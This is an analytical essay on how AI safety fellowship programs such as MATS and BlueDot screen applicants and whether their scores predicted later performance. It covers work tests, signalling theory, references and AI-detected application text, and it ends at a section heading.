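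These detailed accounts come from people who got in somewhere. Rejected applicants often have less to describe because they saw fewer stages. In *I am unable to get any AI safety related fellowships*, an undergraduate who had done some machine-learning research on robustness and security reports rejections from every program they tried. They couldn't tell whether the problem was their experience or their approach.

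An anonymous Glassdoor reviewer reported being rejected by Anthropic in March 2026 after solving three of the four problems on a coding test. The company had contacted the applicant's references before sending the test. A shortfall in technical skill is the most obvious explanation for the rejection, though the applicant didn't see the other candidates' results.

Programs could say more about why they reject applicants. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* criticizes rejection emails for trying to soothe candidates and obscuring why they failed, which doesn't help them improve. Some people stop applying. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* is by someone who put applications first for about seven months in 2025, became discouraged, and now advises people who can afford it to find useful work and start without a program's approval.

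### Neel Nanda's research task

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has worked with about 60 MATS fellows, relies much less on what applicants have already done. He runs his own admissions process within MATS, which he described in 2024 as depending heavily on a work task, with no interviews.

Nanda's call for applications in August 2025 asked people to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice. They could take up to two more hours to write a summary, and general study beforehand didn't count toward the limit. He wanted them to form a hypothesis about a model, look for evidence for and against it, and explain clearly what they had found, ideally teaching him something new.

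About 32 applicants then entered a paid five-week online phase, which ended with two weeks of full-time research in pairs. Nanda chose about eight for the 12-week in-person program, largely based on that research. Ha (2025), in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*, gives the same numbers for the following round.

Nanda was looking for clear writing, good choice of problems, technical skill, truth-seeking, skepticism and pragmatism. He didn't list motivation. On the older page with Sharkey's criteria, he listed enthusiasm and curiosity but gave them little weight because they are "easy to fake and hard to judge from an application". He meant enthusiasm for interpretability, which is different from worry about AI, but his reason for discounting it applies just as well to stated concern.

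The task still selects for enthusiasm, although applicants aren't asked about it. Nanda told people that if it didn't sound fun, they probably shouldn't apply. The task also selects for free time, since 12 hours is a lot to ask of somebody with a full-time job or small children. Nanda tried to make it useful to people who failed, and some told him they had enjoyed it enough to want a research career. *Honest take on AI safety programs*, written by someone several programs rejected, likewise credits those programs with ideas and research skills that nobody could have taught.

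An applicant's choice of problem can show how well they understand the arguments about AI risk. MATS's *Neel Nanda* describes his approach as asking what stands between the present and where we want to be by AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human abilities in all areas), then studying the parts that today's models can help with. Someone who has thought that through should be better at choosing a problem. But Nanda also published a long list of suggested problems, so Petra could pick one and do excellent work without deciding whether AI is dangerous.

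Other mentors may care more about motive. Arthur Conmy interviews people from Nanda's two-week research phase whom Nanda doesn't have room for. In MATS's *Arthur Conmy*, he emphasizes running experiments quickly and choosing the right next steps, and says it also "helps to be motivated" to use interpretability for AI safety.

Nanda's process seems to find people that MATS's composite score would miss. In summer 2026, MATS found 23 of his trainees in its main application pool. Fourteen had missed the cut before the final stage, with an average composite of 2.12. Eight of those 14 still made at least one stream's list, as did five of the nine who had passed. This suggests that grading people's past work and watching them do new work can lead to different choices. It doesn't show that other mentors shared Nanda's judgement, because his own list may account for many of the 13 trainees who were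 listed.

### The research-taste test

Few mentors could read a 12-hour project from every applicant. For summer 2026, MATS offered its Empirical streams a standardized test of *research taste*, meaning judgement about which problems and experiments are worth pursuing. In the two-part test, applicants evaluated an imaginary research direction in a scenario involving nanobots. About 394 people took it because they had applied to streams that used it.

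The applicant who got into the OpenAI stream took a research-taste test of about an hour and a half for autumn 2026. The applicant had to read a fictional scenario related to AI, propose hypotheses and decide which follow-ups to prioritize. The applicant thought the test mainly measured whether people could reason well without becoming overconfident or fixating on irrelevant details.

MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* gives the results for summer 2026 by grade:

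| Grade | Applicants | Average score | Ranked by a stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64.4 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 53.2 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 45.9 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 34.6 | 12% |
| Flagged for cheating | 24 | 64.2 | 12% |

The final score predicted which applicants the streams would rank, with an AUC of 0.634, compared with 0.624 for the composite among the same people. The two scores were almost unrelated (correlation 0.03), so the test probably measured something the composite didn't.

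MATS found that adding the final score to the composite raised the AUC by 0.045, to 0.669. The interval for that gain (−0.005 to 0.095) just includes zero, as does the interval for adding the first part alone.

As with CodeSignal, the AUC may be partly due to reviewers using the scores. MATS's commentary suggests that streams disregarded high scores when there was evidence of cheating, which implies that they saw the scores.

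People flagged for misusing AI tools on the test scored about as well as the top honest group, so anyone who cheats without getting caught can look like an excellent researcher. Nanda avoids this problem by letting applicants use language models for code and writing, reasoning that they would use them as researchers anyway. He judges the result and rejects write-ups that read like careless machine output.

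The test has no questions about motive, and Petra could do well on it. Hugh might too, as he is good at noticing when evidence doesn't support a conclusion. But MATS gave the test only to Empirical applicants, and he can't program.

He would have been more likely to get the policy and governance writing test, which 82 people took. MATS's *D4 — Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* claims that applicants who made a list scored visibly higher, but its own table shows no difference. The 16 ranked applicants and the 66 others both had an average score of 3.2 and a median of 3.5. With only 16 ranked people, the comparison could easily have missed a modest relationship, but it gives no sign that a better answer would have helped Hugh.

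Mentors can give a lot of weight to the longer tests they set. The research-engineering task for Anthropic and OpenAI's joint stream took five hours, so the 87 applicants who completed it spent about 435 hours on it in total. According to MATS, the six who received offers averaged about 32 points, and the 80 rejected after the task averaged 22. Yet 29% of those 80 made at least one other stream's list, so other mentors were still interested in many of them.

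## Statements, records and references as evidence of commitment

Lucia left a marketing job because she was worried about an AI catastrophe. An applicant who mainly wanted the stipend could claim to have lost sleep over AI for years, and the two might look equally committed on a form. A work test wouldn't distinguish them, because people design good experiments for many reasons. Organizers who want committed people have to rely on what applicants say, what they have done and what others say about them.

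### When a claim is worth believing

Economists call a message *cheap talk* when sending it does not in itself leave the sender worse off. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses a hiring example to show when such a message is still worth believing. A company has a demanding job, which suits a very able person, and an easy one, which would bore her. Sally knows how able she is, but the company doesn't. If she would be happiest in the job that suits her, the company can ask her, since a lie would get her the wrong job. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless, she will claim to be very able whether or not she is, and the company will learn nothing from her answer.

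AI safety programs can resemble either case. Someone who doesn't care about AI risk would find it tedious to spend ten evenings in an unpaid reading group about how AI might kill everyone, so the organizers can mostly believe people who say they care. A MATS place comes with a stipend, housing and perhaps a mentor at a leading AI company, so Petra, the machine-learning researcher who has never thought much about AI risk, would want one.

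Applicants and programs often want partly the same thing. Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved in *Strategic Information Transmission* that messages can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are more alike. When preferences differ a little, a vague message can stay believable where a precise one wouldn't. An applicant who is mildly worried about AI might be tempted to rate her worry 80 out of 100 instead of 60. She would be less tempted to claim that she wanted to work on nothing else for the rest of her life, because a mentor might take her at her word. A program could therefore learn something from a choice between two or three very different answers, but almost nothing from a finely graded scale.

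Farrell and Rabin add that people seem to lie less than the theory predicts. So a statement of concern is probably some evidence, but its strength depends on how many unconcerned people make the same statement.

### How coaching weakens a statement

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a program and half of them are concerned about catastrophic AI. If 95% of the concerned applicants say they are, and 20% of the others falsely say the same, the program receives 475 true statements of concern and 100 false ones. A reviewer who reads one of these statements can be 83% confident that the applicant is concerned (475 out of 575), up from 50% before reading it.

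Now suppose coaching raises the 20% to 80%. There are still 475 true statements, but there are also 400 false ones, so the reviewer's confidence falls to 54%. The statement has become almost useless, although the concerned applicants are behaving as before. The coaching needn't be dishonest. People who read BlueDot's published model answers, for example, may conclude that applicants are supposed to mention a risk.

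Silence is still informative. Before the coaching, 25 of the 425 people who stated no concern were concerned (6%), compared with 25 of 125 (20%) afterwards. A program that rejected everyone who was silent would still lose few concerned people, but one of them might be someone like Hugh, who would rather write about his doubts. And once applicants heard about the rule, hardly any would stay silent.

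These rates are assumed. To measure the real ones, a program would have to learn what applicants believe when nothing depends on their answer.

### Signals that cost something

Requiring money or effort to make a claim can make it more believable, but only if the people the employer wants need less of either to make it. Spence (1973) spelled out this condition in *Job Market Signaling*. If the signal is equally hard for everybody to send, everybody who wants the job will send it, and the employer is no better informed.

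Spence imagined some workers worth 2 to an employer and others worth 1. Each unit of education costs the more productive workers 0.5 and the others 1, counting time and effort as well as money. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. A more productive worker who gets the education has 1.25 left after its cost, which beats 1. A less productive worker would have only 0.5 left, so they don't get it. The employer can now tell the two groups apart, even if the education taught nobody anything.

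The same reasoning applies to concern, with a year of running a weekly reading group in place of education. Someone who is worried about AI would probably mind the lost evenings less than someone who isn't, so running the group for a year is stronger evidence of concern than a sentence on a form.

Signals can also become less informative as the reward for sending them rises. If the employer in Spence's example paid 3 instead of 2, the less productive workers would be left with 1.5 after getting the education, so they would get it too, and the employer would have to require more. Similarly, as fellowship stipends rise and alumni find jobs at famous AI companies, a reading group that used to attract only people worried about AI may become worth joining for ambitious people too.

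With the original wages, any requirement between 1 and 2 units separates the workers perfectly, so raising it from 1.1 to 1.9 gives the employer no new information and makes the better workers worse off. A program that wants ever longer records of volunteering may likewise be burdening its most committed applicants without learning anything more about them.

Spence also noted that a signal can work for one quality and not for another. A coding test takes Petra far less effort than it takes Lucia, so it is a reasonable signal of skill but useless as a signal of concern. Leaving a job is better evidence of concern, but it is also easier for people with savings or a well-paid partner.

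Whether anyone can check the claim also matters. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* puts cheap talk at one end of a continuum and information that people can withhold but can't falsify at the other. A published paper is close to the checkable end, while a ticked box for "took a course" is much closer to cheap talk unless somebody follows it up.

### Earlier involvement in AI safety

For summer 2026, MATS asked applicants what kinds of AI safety activities they had done, such as a course or a research program, and how long they had been involved. Both answers describe past behavior, so they should be better evidence of commitment than a statement.

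The number of kinds of engagement signal an applicant showed barely predicted whether the streams ranked them. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports an AUC of 0.525 for all 2,203 applicants, where chance would give 0.5. For the 791 Empirical applicants who reached the streams, it reports 0.518. In a later comparison of apparently the same people, MATS reports 0.572, which is still modest, and doesn't explain the difference.

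The analysts' explanation is that a count doesn't distinguish somebody with one serious program from somebody with three superficial ones. The measure is cruder than that, because it counts categories of activity rather than individual activities. Somebody who did one short course, one weekend event and one reading group could outscore somebody who spent two years in research programs.

Years of involvement did a little better, with an AUC of 0.597. But MATS had usable answers from only 1,235 people, partly because its software discarded any answer longer than 80 characters. It would have excluded an applicant who wrote "about two years of reading, then six months of full-time research after I left my job", even though that answer is useful evidence of her commitment. Five years of involvement might also mean either five years of work or listening to a podcast five years ago. And people who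 started earlier have had longer to publish.

The two measures may be bad at detecting commitment, so these results don't show that mentors ignore it. MATS suggests asking applicants what they built, published or contributed instead, though Lucia might have very little to list. The answers would probably predict the streams' choices better, but partly because they would measure skill.

### References

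A reference has an advantage over an applicant's own statement because someone else has to agree to give it. *Signaling Games* (2007) points out that a good product can probably get an endorsement more easily than a bad one, which again meets Spence's condition. A researcher who worked with a careless intern for three months may hesitate to praise him to colleagues she will see next week.

MATS applicants could name up to two referees, and a language model sorted the referees by where they worked. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports how often streams ranked applicants with and without each type of referee. The groups overlap because an applicant could have referees of two types.

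| Type of referee | Applicants with one | Ranked, with one | Ranked, without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organization | 250 | 19.6% | 7.2% |
| Government or policy organization | 147 | 12.2% | 8.3% |
| University, AI or machine learning | 772 | 11.3% | 7.1% |
| University, social science, humanities or policy | 223 | 10.3% | 8.4% |
| AI or machine-learning company | 324 | 10.2% | 8.3% |
| University, other science or engineering | 444 | 9.7% | 8.3% |
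| Other industry | 296 | 4.4% | 9.2% |

People with a referee at an AI safety organization were 12.4 percentage points more likely to make a list. (MATS's commentary says that government and industry references went with lower chances, but in its own table this is true only of industries outside AI.)

The 12.4-point gap is somewhat too large because the comparison group includes 412 people for whom MATS had no categorized reference. Streams ranked only three of them. MATS collected references after the first screen, so many of these people had probably dropped out before they could supply any. Excluding all 412 reduces the gap to about 10.7 points, which is still larger than the gap for any other type of referee.

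Experience at a safety organization could reflect commitment, skill or access to the field. A person who has worked at one has probably given up other things to do it. She has also done relevant research, which the composite score rewarded, and met people whose names mentors recognize. The people selecting for each stream could read the references when they made their lists, so a familiar name may have helped directly.

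MATS's figures don't show how much each of these contributes. MATS says in its commentary that references add little to what the other measures already capture, but the model behind this claim measured references only by their number and type. To find out, MATS would have to compare applicants with the same skill ratings but different referees. It could also hide the referee's employer from some reviewers, so that they judge the letter by its contents.

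MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports that, in the round before summer 2026, mentors gave the 32 fellows with a referee at a safety organization an average rating of 7.65 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the other 54. That is a small difference between small groups. Among the 59 fellows with complete data, knowing about the referee did not help predict mentors' ratings beyond the scores that central reviewers had already given for research, technical skill and motivation.

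The mentors' ratings don't settle the question about commitment either, because they average four qualities, and MATS says two of these are mission alignment and knowledge of AI safety. A fellow who was already part of the AI safety community could score well on both without being a better researcher or more worried about AI.

Access probably explains a good part of the effect. The analysts recommend the reference as the easiest way to see whether a person is "in the field". But getting into one program tends to help a person get into the next. Someone who joins a small program in London may meet a researcher there who writes her a reference for a bigger one. An equally committed student in a city with no AI safety organizations may get hers from a statistics professor who has never heard of MATS.

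### Returning applicants

About a quarter of the summer 2026 applicants had applied to MATS before. Streams ranked 15.2% of these repeat applicants and 6.2% of first-time applicants. Persistence seems to be a sign of commitment, since people who only half want something often give up after a rejection.

The effort required to reapply doesn't quite support this reading. Reapplying began with a form that took an hour or two, which is little work for a chance at a funded fellowship, whether or not one worries about AI. What people did between the two applications would be better evidence, but the form asked only whether they had applied before.

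MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* says that most of the returners' advantage came from clearing the early stages, because the gap narrowed among Empirical applicants who reached the streams. The gap narrowed only as a ratio, from 2.4 to 1.8. Streams ranked 25.9% of these returners and 14.6% of these first-timers, so the gap in percentage points grew from about 9 to 11.

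By headcount, about 49% of returners and 31% of first-timers reached the final Empirical stage, a ratio of 1.6. Among those who reached it, the streams accepted returners at 1.8 times the rate of first-timers. Mentors' choices therefore contributed at least as much to returners' advantage as the earlier cuts did.

At the final stage the two groups had nearly the same average composite, 2.51 for returners and 2.44 for first-timers. So the composite mostly didn't measure whatever mentors preferred in the returners. Returners may have thought harder about AI safety since their first attempt, learned how to write to a mentor, or got to know some of the mentors. Weaker applicants may also not have reapplied. MATS lists several of these possibilities and recommends recording which round people applied to before and how far they got. It could then at least compare returners who had narrowly missed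 a place with those rejected at the first screen.

### Answers that a language model may have written

A thoughtful page about one particular program used to take an evening to write, and people who didn't much want the place were less likely to put in the time. Language models have removed most of that work.

The best evidence of the effect comes from ordinary hiring. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. According to the Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, employers there receive around 60 applications within minutes, so a letter that clearly addressed the job used to help an applicant stand out. Roberto (2026) quotes the main result, which is that employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers who sent customized applications before language models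 arrived, but not afterwards.

*Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments with cover letters. Language models improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but didn't lead to more interviews, because most of the improvement was in standard passages that mattered little to recruiters. The letters as a whole became less informative, although recruiters who learned that applicants had been using language models placed a higher value on good letters that people had written themselves.

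These studies are about polished writing, not false claims of motive, and employers on Freelancer.com presumably don't select for concern about humanity's future. But the findings probably apply to statements of concern too. A language model can make an application more specific as easily as more fluent, so a detailed account of why an applicant fears a particular risk no longer shows that she spent an evening thinking about it.

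MATS ran its summer 2026 applicants' answers through Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text a language model wrote. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that Pangram flagged at least one answer from 772 of 2,104 applicants, or 37%. It flagged 22% of the answers in which applicants explained their top three choices, apparently in the risk-ranking question, and between 33% and 51% of the answers to track-specific questions. Applicants may have been more willing to explain their priorities in their own words, or those answers may just have been shorter.

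Streams ranked 5.1% of the applicants whose reasoning about the top three was flagged by Pangram as AI-written, compared with 9.7% of those whose reasoning it judged to be human. MATS calls this an "implicit penalty" but admits it can't distinguish a penalty from weaker content. The flagged group also had a lower average composite (1.47 against 1.69), which would have kept more of them from reaching a mentor. Among Empirical applicants who did reach the streams, the detector's highest score for any of a person's answers predicted the outcome only slightly better than chance (AUC 0.552).

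Evidence of AI use did not always end an application either. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* shows that 10 of the 24 people flagged for misusing AI on that test were invited to a work test or interview, or ranked, by streams. The share was the same among people who had honestly scored below expectations.

### What a detector can't tell

A detector can flag a text that a person wrote or pass one that a language model wrote. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* measures these two errors separately for Pangram and several rivals. The first is worse for an honest applicant, who has no good way to prove that she wrote the text herself.

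Kizilcec, a professor quoted in QS Insights' *The Dispatch*, considers AI detectors unreliable and biased against people who aren't native speakers of English. He also thinks admissions officers do only slightly better than chance when they try to spot AI text themselves. But in *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It*, Reagle tested the detector Pangram on 278 pieces of coursework that his students had written before ChatGPT existed, and it correctly judged every one to be human.

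The perfect result on 278 texts is reassuring, but it is compatible with an error rate of about 1%. At that rate, if 1,000 honest applicants each wrote three answers, Pangram would wrongly flag about 30 of them. Such errors would explain only a small part of the 37% at MATS, so most of the flagged applicants probably had some help from a language model.

It is harder to know what kind of help an applicant had. MATS warns that a flag may mean only that someone who writes English as a second language used ChatGPT or Grammarly to edit her own text. Her reasons for applying could be entirely sincere, while another applicant could invent a lifelong fear of AI without any software. Because a detector only offers evidence about who chose the words, a reviewer has to find out whether they are true in some other way, perhaps by asking about them in an interview.

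In May 2026 the MATS analysts recommended a clearer policy on AI use, which they thought would be fairer and would discourage applicants from using AI. MATS now bans AI-written applications, while Nanda allowed applicants to use language models on his research task.

A ban makes most sense for questions about motive, because they are meant to show the applicant's own thinking. But it puts honest applicants at a disadvantage. If Lucia obeys it, she will send a clumsier answer than a less scrupulous rival whose text gets past the detector, and a reviewer who mistakes fluency for conviction will prefer the rival.

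## Whether high scorers did better afterwards

Most of the figures so far show whom programs chose. To find out whether they chose well, organizers have to compare admitted applicants' scores with what they did after getting in. BlueDot, MATS and two university groups have made such comparisons, all of which are limited because nobody can see how the rejected applicants would have done.

### Why a useful score can look useless

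McCurdy and Woodside, who helped run a student fellowship at Yale, reported that their interview scores did not predict which fellows became most involved. A commenter replied that height has little to do with pay among NBA players, but teams aren't making a mistake when they choose tall players.

Part of the explanation is range restriction. Nearly everyone in the NBA is tall, so the remaining differences in height can't explain much. How far a correlation falls depends on how many people a program turns away. Suppose interview scores have a correlation of 0.5 with later performance among everyone a program interviews. If it interviews 40 people and admits the 15 with the highest scores, the correlation among those 15 should be about 0.30. If it interviews only 22 and admits 15, it should be about 0.37. (Both figures assume that scores and performance follow bell curves.)

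Strengths that make up for weaknesses also play a part. A fairly short player gets into the NBA only if he is exceptional at something else, and that raises his pay too. This effect can even make two unrelated qualities look negatively correlated. Suppose 100 applicants fall into four groups of 25: good coders who are committed to AI safety, good coders who aren't, bad coders who are, and bad coders who aren't. A program admits everyone who has at least one of the two qualities. Half of the 50 good coders it admits are committed, but so are all 25 of the bad coders, because they could only get in by being committed. Anyone who studied only the fellows would conclude that good coders are less likely to be committed to AI safety, although the two qualities were unrelated among the applicants.

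### Interview scores at Yale

The Yale fellowship introduced students to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. It wasn't an AI safety course, but like the student groups that run AI safety reading groups, it had more applicants than its facilitators could take. Yale had been one of the few effective altruism groups that advised others to be selective. When the organizers noticed that a couple of people they had barely admitted had become extremely engaged, they decided to check the scores they had given applicants.

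Interviewers had rated each applicant from 1 to 5 on six qualities and added up the ratings, and roughly the top 15 got in. For each round, the organizers later ranked the fellows by how involved they became with the group, from becoming its president at the top to dropping out and never coming back at the bottom. The table shows the correlation between this ranking and the ranking by interview score, with 95% intervals that the organizers gave when a commenter asked for them.

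| Round | Interviewed | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2019 | 22 | −0.23 | −0.75 to 0.50 |
| Autumn 2019 | 30 | 0.10 | −0.37 to 0.69 |
| Spring 2020 | 22 | 0.01 | −0.67 to 0.66 |
| Summer 2020 | 40 | −0.07 | −0.60 to 0.51 |

None of the correlations is statistically significant, but with about 15 fellows in a round, a correlation had to be around 0.5 or more to reach significance. Even if the true correlation among fellows had been 0.3 in every round, all four results would have been insignificant more than 40% of the time.

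If all four rounds measured the same relationship, combining them gives a rough estimate of −0.05, with an interval from about −0.3 to 0.2. A strong link between interview scores and engagement among the fellows therefore looks unlikely, but a weak one is quite possible.

The organizers replied to the basketball objection that they hadn't rejected many people in some rounds, so the fellows were "almost the entire population" of interviewees. This overstates the case a little, since admitting 15 of 22 still means rejecting about a third. But range restriction alone probably can't explain why the scores predicted engagement so poorly. If scores and engagement had a correlation of 0.5 among all interviewees, the correlation among the fellows should have been between 0.30 and 0.37, which is above the combined interval. A correlation of 0.3 among interviewees would just about fit the results.

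There are other reasons why good interview scores might not have led to engagement. One commenter suspected that people who already knew a lot about effective altruism had lost points because the fellowship had less to teach them, and had then become very involved anyway. The ladder of engagement also favored people who like running things. The organizers acknowledged that somebody who finished the fellowship, changed careers because of it and never came to another event would have ranked low.

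The commenter who brought up basketball also suggested measuring engagement among everyone who had applied. But the organizers knew of only about three rejected people who had later become involved, and all three had reapplied and completed the fellowship. Since the fellowship itself presumably makes people more engaged, comparing admitted and rejected applicants would also mix up the program's effect with what the scores predicted. Another commenter proposed a better design, admitting people at random from across the range of scores. Yale came close to this by accident in autumn 2020, when it admitted everyone it interviewed, but it was too early to tell how engaged those fellows would become.

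The Yale organizers no longer trusted their ability to pick the best applicants, but they still thought they could spot people who would never be receptive. For the following round, they planned to accept everyone above a minimum standard, up to 30 people. Applicants had to complete the form, attend the interview, have enough time and avoid saying things that seemed to contradict effective altruism directly.

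### Group interviews at the London School of Economics

The effective altruism group at the London School of Economics (LSE) ran the same kind of check after its first introductory fellowship, which also wasn't an AI safety course. The group had too many applicants to interview individually, so it held online sessions for four to six people at a time, each lasting a little over an hour, while a facilitator took notes. Applicants discussed an article, estimated how many piano tuners there are in London, and debated whether it is better to remove 100 tonnes of carbon from the atmosphere or save a child from malaria. The organizers also rated written answers and résumés for altruism, career prospects, open-mindedness, commitment and understanding of effective altruism.

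Fellows who scored one standard deviation higher in the group interview later scored about 0.74 standard deviations higher for how well they contributed to discussions. None of the written ratings helped predict this discussion score. The interview score and prior understanding of effective altruism helped predict overall performance, which combined discussion with involvement in the group. The ratings of altruism, prospects, open-mindedness and commitment did not.

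This fits the idea that watching people argue is a good way to find out whether they argue well. But the facilitators who listened to the interviews may also have scored the discussions, so a good first impression could have influenced both.

The sample was also tiny. The overall application score explained about 35% of the differences in performance but was significant only at the 10% level, which implies about ten fellows if the group used an ordinary significance test. When the group gave the interview and each of the five written ratings its own weight, the share explained rose to 69%. Six columns of random numbers would be expected to explain about two thirds of the differences among ten people, because a formula with that many adjustable weights can closely fit even unrelated data from so few people, a problem called *overfitting*.

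The finding that altruism and commitment were useless predictors is therefore as fragile as the finding that interviews worked. It also depended on which outcome was measured. People whom the organizers rated as more altruistic got more involved with the group, while those rated as more committed got less involved. The organizers wondered whether committed fellows had spent their time on extra reading, but thought small samples could easily explain this. They suggested giving the interview nearly all the weight in future, but data from ten people are weak support for that.

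### Ratings and results on BlueDot's alignment course

BlueDot had far more participants. Jones compared people whose applications to the March 2024 alignment course received a "strong yes" with everyone else who took it.

| On the course | "Strong yes" | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| A facilitator singled them out as promising | 11% | 5% |
| They submitted a high-quality project | 14% | 12% |
| They missed at most one session | 28% | 30% |

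Only the difference in facilitators' recommendations was statistically significant (p = 0.04). With three outcomes, there is about a one in seven chance that at least one would look significant by luck. The comparison is also limited to people BlueDot had accepted, and BlueDot had mostly turned away applicants with lower ratings.

Facilitators led the weekly discussions, so their praise could reflect how well someone engaged with the arguments. It could also reflect what had already impressed BlueDot, such as a senior job in government. Jones found that facilitators varied a fair bit in whom they recommended.

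Projects are a more demanding test, because a high-quality project had to be new, clearly explained, useful to others and directly relevant to AI safety. The top-rated applicants were often keener to learn and to get into AI safety, but they were also busier, and some didn't see the point of a course project when they did similar work in their jobs. Jones concluded from interviews with participants that these differences might be canceling each other out. Attendance and projects may therefore be poor measures of how much good these people will do.

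Career stage predicted results better than the ratings did. Among PhD students, 27% submitted high-quality projects, compared with only 6% of postdocs and professors. Professionals attended 7.6 sessions on average, and undergraduates attended 5.9.

BlueDot also admitted a few high-school students, after setting a very high bar and trying to select for commitment. They attended 4.5 sessions on average, the fewest of any group. This is the closest thing in these studies to a test of screening for commitment, and the screening seems to have failed. But there were only a few of these students, and even those who were sincere when they applied may have had exams later.

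Jones also found that reviewers had rated 20% of the strongest participants' applications "neutral", compared with 25% for everyone on the course. He took this as a sign that the ratings had some predictive power, but this reasoning is partly circular because he counted anyone with a "strong yes" application as a strong participant.

Where applicants came from is more informative. BlueDot accepted most applicants from LessWrong and 80,000 Hours, and 30% and 16% of those participants, respectively, submitted high-quality projects. Of the few people it accepted through LinkedIn advertisements, none produced a high-quality project and a third dropped out, about twice the average rate. So reviewers did seem to favor groups that later did well, even though they mostly didn't know where applicants had come from. Jones's explanation for LessWrong's results is that its users are used to doing small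 research projects and writing them up, which is a skill that doesn't require much concern about AI.

Applicants who came from Rational Animations, a video channel, complicate the pattern. BlueDot accepted only 15% of them, but 45% of those accepted missed at most one session, the highest share for any source, and only 9% dropped out. As with the short basketball players, when a program takes few people from a group, those few tend to be exceptional, so their success is weak evidence about the rest of the group.

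### Coding scores and mentors' ratings at MATS

MATS has the most detailed outcome data, because mentors rate their fellows from about 1 to 10 on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment. For the three rounds before summer 2026 (round 10.0), it has both coding scores and mentors' ratings.

The CodeSignal programming test predicted who got into those rounds, but among the fellows it didn't predict the average of the four ratings. MATS calls this the "CodeSignal paradox". The table gives the correlation between coding scores and each rating.

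| Round | Fellows | Average rating | Domain skill | Research execution | AI safety knowledge | Mission alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 57 | −0.11 | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.18 | −0.29 |
| 8.0 | 70 | −0.18 | −0.12 | −0.08 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| 9.0 | 71 | 0.02 | 0.08 | −0.04 | 0.05 | −0.14 |

The basketball objection applies much more strongly here than at Yale, because only 8% to 13% of the people who took the test in each round got in, and reviewers could see the scores. A test can be useful for screening out people who can't program even if it can't distinguish between good programmers. These correlations are some evidence against preferring a brilliant score to a good one, but only weak evidence for admitting people with terrible scores.

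MATS describes the correlations between coding test scores and the separate ratings as small and inconsistent. That is fair for three of the four ratings, but the correlation with mission alignment is negative in all three rounds. Mentors tended to see fellows who did better on the coding test as less committed. The combined correlation across rounds is about −0.25, which is unlikely to be chance even allowing for the four ratings tested.

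This correlation could arise if MATS let strength in one area make up for weakness in another. An applicant who had never thought much about AI risk might get in because she coded very well, while someone with a mediocre coding score needed another strength, which in those rounds could have been years of involvement in AI safety. The correlation would then reflect how MATS selected people and wouldn't show that strong programmers in general care less. But strong programmers may really have been less committed, perhaps because they had more jobs to choose from. To tell these explanations apart, MATS would need a measure of commitment for the people it rejected.

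There is a similar reversal with referees. In summer 2026, applicants with a referee from a university AI or machine-learning department were more likely than others to make a stream's list. But MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports that in the round before, the 40 fellows with such a referee got an average rating of 7.18, compared with 7.67 for the other 46. This gap is bigger than the one favoring fellows with a referee at an AI safety organization, but some gaps this size will appear by chance when several types of referee are compared.

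### How much the whole application predicted

MATS also tested how much of the variance in mentors' average ratings (how much the ratings differed from each other) it could explain using everything it had recorded about applicants. Explaining all of it would mean that MATS could have calculated each fellow's rating before the program began, while explaining none would mean that guessing the same number for everybody would have worked as well.

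The last two columns below are calculated from MATS's figures, assuming that the formula used five measures in 7.0 (the coding score, education and three counts of skills) and nine in the later rounds, when the central reviewers' four scores were also available.

| Round | Fellows | Variance explained | What random numbers would explain | Explained, adjusted for the number of measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
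| 7.0 | 57 | 8% | 9% | about 0% |
| 8.0 | 67 | 34% | 14% | 23% |
| 9.0 | 55 | 26% | 17% | 12% |

MATS sums this up by saying that applications explain less than 25% of the variance, or "at most ~25%" on the front page of its analyses, but two of the three figures in the table are higher. MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* prints the claim next to the figures that contradict it. It also gives different numbers of fellows for two of the rounds, 37 and 58 instead of 57 and 67.

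The claim may still be right, for a reason MATS doesn't give. As at LSE, a formula with many weights, fitted to few people, partly fits noise, and the usual adjustment for this brings all three figures below 25%. In MATS 7.0, the application explained no more than random numbers would have.

Human reviewers seem to have added information in the two later rounds. MATS's *C5 — Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* compares their four scores with counts of skills that a language model found in the same applicants' materials. The reviewers' scores explained 16% of the variance among 86 fellows in 8.0 and 18% among 59 in 9.0, while the model's counts explained 5% and 6%, hardly more than chance. MATS notes that the counts were a crude version of the model's grading, and the comparison didn't test the full ratings used in the summer 2026 composite.

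One of the reviewers' four scores was for motivation, which MATS later left out of the composite. The 16% and 18% are for all four scores together, so they don't show whether the motivation score was useful. Publications or research independence might account for both figures. On its front page, MATS calls the publication score the most consistent signal across rounds, but in its more detailed analysis it says that no feature was consistently strong. The publication score was available for only two of the three rounds.

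Publications after the program would be a useful outcome because they don't depend on a mentor's opinion. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports AUCs between 0.72 and 0.78 for predicting who published, compared with 0.68 for the composite among finalists. MATS warns that its AUCs are probably optimistic, and they may not show any predictive power, because MATS tested each formula on the same people it had used to choose the weights. In 9.0, 13 of 87 fellows had published. By a rough calculation, nine meaningless measures weighted this way would reach an AUC of about 0.75 in a group like that, and MATS got 0.753. The figure for 8.0 comes from only 21 people.

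### What mentors' ratings can't settle

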